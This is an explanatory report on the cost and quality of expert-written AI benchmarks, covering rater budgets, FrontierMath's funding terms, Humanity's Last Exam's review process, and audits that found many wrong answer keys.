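When humans also judge the responses, the builder has to decide how many should judge each one. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research simulation of this choice. The researchers started from real datasets with many human ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. They simulated two models that differed in quality, then varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500. For each combination, they tested whether the comparison would detect the difference at the usual statistical threshold, where a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time between equally good models.

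The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Adding items helped more than adding raters when measuring how often a model matched the majority of raters, but measuring how well it captured the whole range of opinion required more raters. The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. With a good split, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, while a larger budget with a bad split could still give an unreliable result.

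These findings come from subjective tasks and may not apply to chemistry or tax law. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who reads it, so disagreement among raters is part of what the researchers want to measure. When two chemists disagree about the product of a reaction, at least one is wrong, and a short adjudication may be more useful than eight more opinions.

The other difference is that comments already exist, whereas experts have to write the items of an expert evaluation. A standard result from survey sampling shows why this matters. Suppose writing an item costs *w* and one expert's verdict on a response costs *g*. Let *V*₁ be how much the true scores vary between items, and *V*₂ how much experts' verdicts vary on the same response, both as variances. With *N* items and *K* experts per response, the variance of the average score is (*V*₁ + *V*₂/*K*)/*N*, and the budget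 is *N*(*w* + *Kg*). The most precise average for a fixed budget comes from

*K* = √((*w*/*g*) × (*V*₂/*V*₁))

When items are nearly free, as social media comments are, the formula gives as few raters per item as possible, which agrees with the result for majority opinion. If an item costs seven times as much as a verdict, which is the ratio between writing and reviewing in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, and experts vary half as much as items do, *K* is 1.9, so about two experts should judge each response. But if the builder tests ten models on the same items, the writing cost per model drops to a tenth, and one expert per response is best. These figures apply only to the precision of an average score. A builder who wants to know how experts disagree still needs many of them on the same item.

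### Writing once and grading every time

The $576,000 in the worked budget is a one-off cost, but the cost of expert grading recurs with every model. Suppose the 500 items were open-ended and cost the same to write, and two experts each spent 15 minutes on every response at $100 an hour. Grading one response per item would cost $25,000 per model, so grading 23 models would cost about as much as writing the items.

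The figures for DRBench Pro show how much an AI grader can save. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade 2,304 research reports for $629, or an average of 27 cents each. For comparison, their human annotators checked 12 reports against rubric criteria, which required judging 3,695 report-criterion pairs, or about 308 per report. Two people labeled each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Assuming each label takes a minute, the two initial labels per pair add up to more than ten hours per report. At $25 an hour, that is about $257 per report, and grading all 2,304 this way would cost roughly $590,000.

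Having experts grade a sample to check the AI grader is also a recurring cost, because each new AI grader needs a new check. Unell and colleagues calculate that their way of choosing the sample saves up to $1,042 on one medical dataset. That saving is useful to a small academic team but tiny compared with the cost of writing a large benchmark.

Renewing a test adds to the writing cost. If the team in the worked budget replaced 35% of its questions, the share Goldfarb and colleagues aim for, each renewal would require 175 new questions and cost about $202,000. Harder replacements would cost more.

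### What the funder receives in return

Few academic groups can spend half a million dollars on one test, and the organizations most able to pay are often those whose models it will measure. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath after Epoch AI had approached several potential funders and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* lists the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it may not share the questions or answers without OpenAI's written permission.

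Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a supporter, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract had never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI had told some of them, but not systematically.

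After criticism, Epoch AI acknowledged that its communication should have been more systematic and transparent. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. A staff member also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

That promise only partly addresses the concern, because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a lab runs ten versions of a model on 300 problems, and each version has a true accuracy of 25%. If their results varied independently, the best of the ten would score almost 29% on average, and the lab might release that version and report its score. The real effect would be smaller, since versions of one model tend to fail the same problems. A lab that can run the test every week also learns which training changes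 raise the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its agreement.

The holdout set is a sensible safeguard because no developer has its solutions, but it is small. A model that solves 25% of 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the holdout could reveal a grossly inflated score but probably not an advantage of four or five points. A larger holdout could detect smaller advantages, but it would leave the funder with fewer of the solutions it paid for.

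For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues instead published the 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set to detect models overfitted to the public ones. No company gets privileged access to the public questions, but all of them can train on the published answers, deliberately or by accident.

A builder who keeps a test from everyone, including its funder, probably gives up money. The founders Barber and Denain interviewed said that exclusive deals for training tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so labs value sole access highly. A builder who won't sell sole access may have a smaller budget, which would mean fewer questions or fewer checks.

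## How are questions and answers written and checked before release?

One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam is about the angles between four distant stars. To one observer, every pair of stars is the same angle apart. To a second observer, moving relative to the first, stars 1 and 2 are 90 degrees apart, and star 3 is 135 degrees from each. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4.

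In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck many of the exam's physics questions. One of them noticed a wrong answer key that had passed every check before publication. The key was −√2, but the right answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The question's author had done the algebra correctly but got the final arithmetic wrong. A negative answer was also clearly impossible, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither part of the fraction can be negative.

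### The route through Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues asked each contributor for a question, its answer, a detailed solution, the academic subject, and their name and affiliation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

The submission system then put each question to several AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the answer key. A model that answered 2 − √2 to the question about the stars would therefore have been marked wrong.

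The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human experts, who had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and comments to help the author revise it. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round, according to the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organizers then picked the most thorough reviewers to grade questions again with the earlier comments available, and gave final approval themselves. This process produced the 2,500 public questions and the private set.

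Before release, students from leading US universities also fully solved two samples of 200 questions. The organizers used the errors found in the first sample to look for similar ones in the rest of the exam. After release, they invited the public to report errors through a bug bounty and checked each report, consulting the question's author where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

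### Five minutes per question

Phan and colleagues told first-round reviewers to check whether the answer was plausible, but excused them from this check if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. They expected each review to take three to five minutes. The scoring scale was mostly about how advanced and challenging the question was, and reviewers who doubted the answer could mark it "unsure". So a question could get a high score from a reviewer who had never worked out the answer.

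The rule makes sense given the number of questions. Reviewing each of 13,000 questions twice, at four minutes per review, takes about 1,700 hours. At 35 minutes per review, as in the worked budget, it would take about 15,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at the same $100 an hour. Fully checking only the 2,500 selected questions at the end would have been much cheaper. Having two experts solve each one would take about 2,900 hours and cost $290,000, less than the prize fund. The true cost would probably be higher, since the 35-minute figure comes from GPQA and many of these questions are harder.

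Short reviews revealed that some questions passed the model filter only because badly formatted formulas made them hard to read. According to the reviewer instructions, models often answer such questions correctly once someone fixes the formatting. *SciDocBench* (2026), a benchmark about understanding scientific papers, addresses this by requiring the author to rerun all four screening models if the question, the answer or the location of the supporting evidence changes.

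### Solving the question without seeing the answer

Stronger checks take more expert time, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | Errors it usually catches | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model filter | Questions that are too easy | Wrong keys and unclear wording |
| Five-minute review | Vague wording, undefined terms, topics outside the rules | Mistakes inside a long solution |
| Solving without the answer | Wrong keys, missing information | Mistakes that the solver shares with the author |
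| Second independent check, with adjudication | One reviewer's slips and gaps in knowledge | Assumptions that everyone in the field makes |
| Author's rebuttal | Reviewers' own mistakes | Errors that the author defends persuasively |
| Public bug reports | Errors that only a few specialists would notice | Errors in private questions, or in ones nobody reads closely |

Reviewers who read a written solution can easily accept its assumptions without noticing them. One question in PRISM-Physics, a set of physics problems, asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. A reviewer who already knows the answer is 33 nanoseconds may not notice the omission, while someone trying to solve the problem gets stuck immediately. For two of the benchmarks they audited, Ansari and colleagues therefore had reviewers outline their own approach before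 reading the reference solution. The official solutions for one of these, CritPt, aren't public, so reviewers had to derive every answer themselves.

A blind check can cover just part of a test. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark on insurance claims, had four claims experts check about 10% of its case families. They worked in two pairs, and both members of a pair judged the same claims from the files and rules alone, without seeing the reference labels or payout amounts. Within each pair, the experts agreed on about 91% of judgments (Cohen's kappa just above 0.8). This shows that different experts applying the rules reach much the same result. To find errors in the answer key, the builder also has to compare the experts' judgments with it.

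When a solver's answer differs from the key, the solver may be wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 100 have wrong keys, and an expert correctly answers 80% of the other 900. The expert will disagree with the key on 180 of those 900. If the expert repeats the author's mistake on 10 of the questions with wrong keys, the other 90 will also be disputed. The key is right in two-thirds of these 270 disputes. A builder who discarded all 270 questions would lose a fifth of those with correct keys, probably the hardest ones.

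Adding a second solver greatly reduces false alarms. If the builder flags a question only when neither solver matches the key, and the solvers' errors are independent, false alarms fall from 180 to 36, while the number of wrong keys found falls only from 90 to 81. In practice the improvement is smaller, because two experts tend to fail on the same hard questions.

### When experts disagree

Many mistaken objections are resolved once the question's author can reply. Phan and colleagues describe a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers after several reviews and a rebuttal. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count an answer as disputed, the figure would have been 25%. In several cases, a reviewer knew of something essential that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. But someone other than the author should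 make the final decision, because authors want their questions accepted, especially when prizes or co-authorship depend on it.

For *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark about evidence in scientific figures, the second reviewer worked without seeing the first one's decision. A senior reviewer who hadn't taken part in the initial review then settled any disagreements, which arose on 24 of the 235 tasks kept.

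Disagreement was more common in Ansari and colleagues' audit. For each of 196 questions that a model had apparently failed, two reviewers labeled whether the model, the automatic grader or the question was at fault. They disagreed on 56 (29%), close to the 30% assumed in the worked budget, and a third review settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was. The reviewers had seen the reference solution and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have pushed them toward the same verdict, so fully independent reviewers might have disagreed more often.

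Some benchmark builders discard questions that remain in dispute. For FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues required the writer and reviewer to reach consensus, with at least one independent review for short-answer questions and two for open-ended ones. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a set of web-research questions written in a university course. Disputed questions went back to their writers, and the organizers removed any still in dispute after revision.

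Zhai and colleagues defend such caution by arguing that a faulty question distorts the scores, while removing a sound one mainly reduces coverage. This is true of any single question, but across a whole test the disputed questions are probably harder than average, and removing them all leaves an easier test that favors conventional answers. For a benchmark meant to challenge the best models, it may be worth paying an adjudicator to save some of them.

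### One defensible answer

A question is faulty if another answer is as correct as the reference answer. QuestBench's reviewers had to find authoritative sources for the reference answer and confirm that no other answer was right. Ruling out other answers is harder because it means looking for possibilities that the question's writer didn't consider.

Often the problem with a question is an unstated assumption. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting quantum spins, with the interaction strength set to 1. Physicists write this interaction with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Both answers are defensible, so Ansari and colleagues' reviewer added the exact formula to the question.

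A missing phrase can reverse the correct answer to a question. One question in UGPhysics, an undergraduate physics benchmark, is about a particle on a spring with friction. Critical damping is the level of friction at which the particle settles as fast as possible without overshooting. The question is whether the particle can ever return to its resting point sooner with less friction than this. The answer key gives "no", which would be correct if the question had included "without overshooting", but the correct answer to the question as written is "yes".

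Similar problems arise when a question leaves out units, a date or the required precision. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to make sure that legal questions had a date, such as "as of 2024", and that numerical answers had at most two or three decimals.

The builder also has to decide which forms of an answer to accept. One question in the physics benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around some balls of weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key was √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's grading program compared them by their form and gave the model zero. Phan and colleagues avoided this by using an AI grader, which they told not to solve the problem.

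How far a numerical answer may differ from the reference answer depends on the question. A diver who falls 10 meters hits the water at 14.0 meters per second if gravity is 9.8 m/s², and at 14.1 if the solver rounds gravity to 10. A 2% tolerance accepts both answers, but a 0.5% tolerance rejects the second, which is fair only if the question specifies 9.8. The final reviewers for *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had to check that tolerances were neither impossibly narrow nor too permissive.

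Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems, but they can have a less obvious one. According to the *Nature* version of the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, some questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, and some outside reviewers mistakenly looked for sources that would establish the answer on its own instead of comparing the options. The best of five explanations may still be doubtful, and a sixth might be better. An expert can reasonably object that none of them is established if the question asks for "the correct" explanation, but can defend one choice if it asks for "the most plausible of these". The answer key then depends on the list of options, so anyone who adds or changes an option has to check the key again.

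### Answers that a program can check

In FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function called `answer()`, which takes no inputs and must return its result within 30 seconds. The time limit stops a model from submitting a slow search in place of a result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the prompt states the required type of answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A function can also return a matrix or a number too long to type out.

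*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a script that compares the result with the known solution. The mathematicians also had to make the questions "guessproof", meaning that a guess had less than a 1% chance of being correct, compared with 20% on a question with five options.

This makes grading reliable, but the script only compares the model's answer with the one a mathematician stored, so it can't detect when the stored answer is wrong. Although every problem had been peer reviewed, Epoch AI had to correct 135 problems and remove 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the set.

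Some unsolved problems don't need a stored answer. Finding three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42 took mathematicians until 2019, but a computer can check the solution instantly. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research problems of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each has its own *verifier*, a program that tests whether a submitted object has the required properties.

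Writing these programs takes a lot of expert work, and they can be wrong too. Epoch AI tests them on problem variants with known solutions, and reports a solved problem in its headline results only after a mathematician confirms the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that two problems were withdrawn in July 2026 because their verifiers might not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

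Some verifiers also accept strong evidence in place of proof. A program that factors certain very large numbers within a time limit almost certainly uses a new mathematical idea, but this doesn't prove that its method always works. A verifier can usually confirm only that an object exists, so if there is no such object, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that this is the case for 10–40% of the problems.

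### Does the formal statement ask the intended question?

Formal proof avoids these last two difficulties. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Another program, Comparator, confirms that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, without adding assumptions, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

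GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems in the standard test, and nobody had to read its Lean proofs to know that they were valid. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which AI systems wrote ordinary proofs and 30 expert referees had to review 39 submissions. But Lean makes the model's task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model found an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

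Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. One of the 68 conjectures says that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*. A hypothetical mistake would be to formalize it with Lean's division for natural numbers, which drops the remainder. Then 4/5, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would all equal 0, so the conjecture would hold for *n* = 5 because 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The same argument works for every larger *n*, and 3 and 4 are just as easy. A model could prove this version in a few lines, and Comparator would accept the proof.

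In other cases, the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, where density can be defined in several ways. An AI agent disproved the conjecture for one definition and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third. Lean can check each result, but it can't check which of the three definitions Erdős meant.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose which question to use when a problem contained several. He picked the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem. Few people know both the problems and Lean well enough to do this check. When it published the benchmark, Epoch AI acknowledged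 that its staff were not Lean experts and that the new statements might contain errors, and it was looking for more experts to review them.

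## How often are expert-written answers wrong?

Published audits of expert-written tests find faults in about 5% to more than 40% of questions. Some of that range reflects real differences between tests, but much of it comes from what the auditors counted as a fault and how closely they looked. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are the most useful cases because each has had several audits with very different results.

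### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. The auditors combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

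One of these questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, and that published estimates of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. Another question asks what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating. The key is nectar, and the author's explanation mentions several papers, but FutureHouse could find records of nectar feeding only for related insects. The key could still be right, since the papers may exist somewhere obscure. The 29% therefore includes both answers that are almost certainly wrong and answers that outsiders couldn't confirm.

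The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, reported lower figures from their own reviews.

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| The exam's makers | All subjects | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts still disagree after several reviews and a rebuttal | About 18% |
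| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees | 25% |

The counting rule explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%. The makers' figure rose to 25% when they counted an answer as wrong if even one reviewer disagreed with it, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. The remaining four points are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error.

If one reviewer's disagreement is enough to count an answer as wrong, some correct answers will be included because the reviewer was mistaken. The stricter rule misses errors that only one reviewer recognizes. The true error rate in these subjects could easily be higher or lower than 18%.

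The 15.4% figure covers the whole exam, including a lot of mathematics, where two competent people who disagree can usually find out who is right. If it comes from one of the makers' samples of 200 questions, its margin of error is about five points, so the gap between it and the 18% may be due to chance.

Phan and colleagues defend these rates as normal for difficult tests, and point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. Some of that disagreement arises because several treatments may be reasonable, whereas the exam's reviewers had instructions to accept only questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer". By that standard, a question that still divides specialists after a rebuttal is faulty even if its answer key is right.

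### Why a model filter concentrates errors

FutureHouse blamed the incentives for the wrong answers. Contributors had to write questions that AI models failed, and reviewers could skip any answer that would take more than five minutes to check. The first requirement would lead to wrong answers even if every contributor were careful and honest.

Suppose experts submit 2,000 questions and 5% of them, or 100, have wrong answer keys. The screening models solve 80% of the other 1,900, so the filter discards 1,520 and keeps 380. It also keeps the 100 questions with wrong keys, because the models appear to fail them. Of the 480 questions that remain, 100, or 21%, have wrong keys.

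In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong answers and *p* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

share of survivors with wrong answers = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*))

The problem gets worse as the screening models get better:

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong questions left | Wrong share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
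| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 90% | 190 | 100 | 34% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

The experts are as accurate in the last row as in the first, yet most of the finished test is wrong. This can happen without a bad contributor. A specialist who submits 20 questions and has two accepted may find that one was hard and the other contained a slip.

The calculation slightly overstates the effect, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the author. If the models matched 20 of the 100 wrong answers, the filter would remove those 20, and the wrong share at *p* = 80% would fall from 21% to 17%. Human review after the filter helps more, but reviewers would have to catch 80 of the 100 wrong answers, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the wrong share back to the original 5%.

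The figures for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts, or roughly 19%, passed the filter. If every attempt with a wrong answer key passed, an error rate of only 3% among all attempts would become 15% among those that passed, and 5.4% would become FutureHouse's 29%. This is a rough estimate, because some attempts were probably new versions of earlier ones and human reviewers then changed the set of questions. Still, a 5% error rate would be a good result for most experts on their first attempt at writing difficult questions.

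### What HLE-Verified found

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 public questions in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the wording, the answer and the author's reasoning separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, to show where their answers repeatedly differed from the answer key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to think its wording and answer were right. They passed 668 questions without changes.

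The other 73% weren't necessarily wrong, because a question passed only if it was shown to be correct. In the second stage, two separate teams of experts proposed repairs to the flawed questions that seemed fixable. They corrected the wording first, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. AI models also suggested repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 unresolved.

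The 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers either, since some repairs changed only the author's reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. The change in AI models' scores is a better guide. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and summarize the average gain as 7 to 10 percentage points. The seven models with detailed results gained 7.8 to 11.5 points. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points.

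Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed, provided that its scores on the rest stayed the same. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies that 26% of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed. The gains of four other models also imply 26%, and those of the remaining two imply 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of these questions had a fault that could affect the score and that the team thought it could fix. Some of these faults were only in the wording, and in computer science almost 95% of the wording faults were formatting errors. But the 689 unresolved questions probably include more wrong answer keys.

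In biology and medicine, Zhai and colleagues judged the answer wrong for 38% of the questions that had failed the first stage. If biology and medicine questions passed that stage at the same rate as the whole exam, about 28% of all answers in those subjects were wrong. That assumption may not hold, but the estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure for biology and chemistry. Most of the doubtful physics answers remained uncertain, so it is unclear whether physicists made fewer mistakes or wrote questions that are harder to check.

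The results also support the explanation based on the model filter. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the changed questions correctly, compared with about 40% of the others (calculated from its overall score and the 26% share). The other six models also did better on the changed questions. A question that got through the filter because its key was wrong didn't have to be difficult, so it should be easier than average once the key is corrected.

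### FrontierMath's second version

The published error rate for FrontierMath rose after almost every closer review. At the benchmark's announcement in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 5% of problems. They compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems at that time, but assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious.

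In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI thought that most of the flags were valid, but wanted humans to review them before it published new scores. The second version, released on June 12, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the problems, more than the review had flagged.

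If the 2024 subsample had the same share of faulty problems as the final set, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. They were mathematicians checking problems in their own subject, but a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and some take days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". A dropped factor near the end of a long solution is easy to miss, like the slip in the Humanity's Last Exam question about four stars.

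FrontierMath divides its problems into four tiers of difficulty, with Tier 4 the hardest. Epoch AI found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and in 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%), so the hardest problems weren't faulty more often. But the faulty problems in Tier 4 were much harder to fix, and Epoch AI removed seven of the 19, compared with only five of the 128 in the lower tiers. The numbers for Tier 4 are small, but it makes sense that a research-level problem with a broken argument would often have no easy fix.

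After the corrections, every model scored higher and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the Tier 4 record from before the audit, 38% by GPT-5.4 Pro.

These two records are 50 points apart, but part of that gap comes from the answer keys. If GPT-5.4 Pro earned no credit on the faulty Tier 4 problems, and would have done as well on them as on the others had they been sound, its score would rise from 38% to 38/62, or about 61%. On those assumptions, better keys account for 23 of the 50 points and a better model for the other 27. A proper comparison needs the same model's score on both versions.

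### Ceilings and distorted comparisons

A perfect model can score at most 1 − *e*, where *e* is again the share of wrong answers in the key. On Humanity's Last Exam, this maximum would be about 85% if the makers' disagreement rate were the true error rate. On its text-only biology and chemistry questions, the maximum would be 71% based on FutureHouse's figure. On the first version of FrontierMath, it was about 58% if every fault caused the correct answer to be marked wrong. The real maximum was probably somewhat higher, because some corrections may have clarified a question whose key was already right.

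A low ceiling on achievable scores can make models look as if they have reached their limits. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of many models and found that 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) had each been solved at least once. More attempts helped less and less. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 45% in at least one of 16 runs, and 46% in at least one of 32. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

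From this, Epoch AI estimated that repeated runs of all these models would level off below 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. But a problem with a wrong answer key also seems out of reach, because correct solutions are marked wrong every time. The later audit found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The remaining 57% matches the share that the models had already solved, though this is partly a coincidence, because the models surely failed some sound problems and matched some keys that Epoch AI later corrected. Still, many of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

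Wrong answer keys can also distort comparisons between models. If neither model matches any wrong keys, both lose the same proportion of their score. Their order stays the same, but a 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points when 20% of the keys are wrong. The order can change when one model matches more of the wrong keys than the other. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong. Model A solves 90% of the questions with correct keys and matches 5% of the wrong keys, while model B solves 86% and matches 30%. A then scores 77.3% and B 77.6%, so the weaker model ranks first.

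A model might match a wrong answer key because it has seen the published answer or because it relies on the same bad source as the question's author. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official US standard as applying that limit only to vials, so an ampule would have to be used immediately. A set of slides available online suggests that the limit covers ampules too, and FutureHouse noted that AI research tools often repeat the key's answer after finding them. Models that rely on the slides therefore score better on this question than models that read the standard carefully.

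The repairs to Humanity's Last Exam didn't change the order of the seven models on the full set of text-only questions, but they narrowed some of the gaps, which is the opposite of what the simple calculation predicts. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions, Gemini had matched 19% of the original keys and DeepSeek only 8%, so Gemini had more points to lose. Some of its matches were probably legitimate, because bad formatting doesn't always stop a strong model from finding the right answer. GPT-5.2 also rose from third place to first on the changed questions, so a small part of a test is more likely than the total score to give a wrong impression of a model's strengths.

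Errors also affect measures of confidence. Many evaluations compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The difference is the *calibration error*, which is zero if the model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The original exam had made the model look extremely overconfident, partly because some correct answers it was sure of were marked wrong.

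A score above the ceiling can also be a warning sign. If careful auditors find that 20% of a test's keys are wrong, and a model scores 85%, the model must have matched at least a quarter of the wrong keys. That would be a good reason to check whether the answers had leaked into its training data.

### Using AI to find wrong answers

Mathematicians would need 3,500 hours to solve all 350 FrontierMath problems from scratch, at ten hours each. AI models can attempt every problem many times, and experts then only have to examine the ones where something looks wrong. The FrontierMath audit is good evidence that this works, since earlier human reviews had missed most of the faults.

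An audit of MMLU, a much easier test, gives a better idea of how often such flags are right. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes work by Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 multiple-choice questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 (about nine in ten) had wrong answer keys.

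The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 69 cases. Replacing every disputed key with that answer would have fixed those 61 questions but put a wrong or doubtful answer into the other eight. Automatic replacement would probably do much worse on research-level questions, where models make more mistakes. Agreement among 12 models is also weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent experts, because models learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same common errors.

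The bigger risk is in the questions that such an audit leaves out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys, and the leading models give the same wrong answer as the key on 10 of those. An audit limited to questions where the models disagree with the key can find at most 90 of the errors. The other 10 give the models credit for wrong answers. Correcting only the errors found this way tends to raise the models' scores, and no step in the process would lower them.

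Builders can test for this cheaply by having experts solve a random sample of the questions where the models' answers match the key. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate among such questions is probably below 3%. When a model's answer differs from the key, the experts should solve the question before seeing the model's answer and accept a new key only if they can derive it or find a source for it.

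Zhai and colleagues took some of these precautions. They treated repeated failures by the models as a reason for experts to look again, and did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. Human experts made the final decisions, but AI models very likely influenced them, because the models proposed some of the repairs after seeing other models' answers and then checked the repaired questions.

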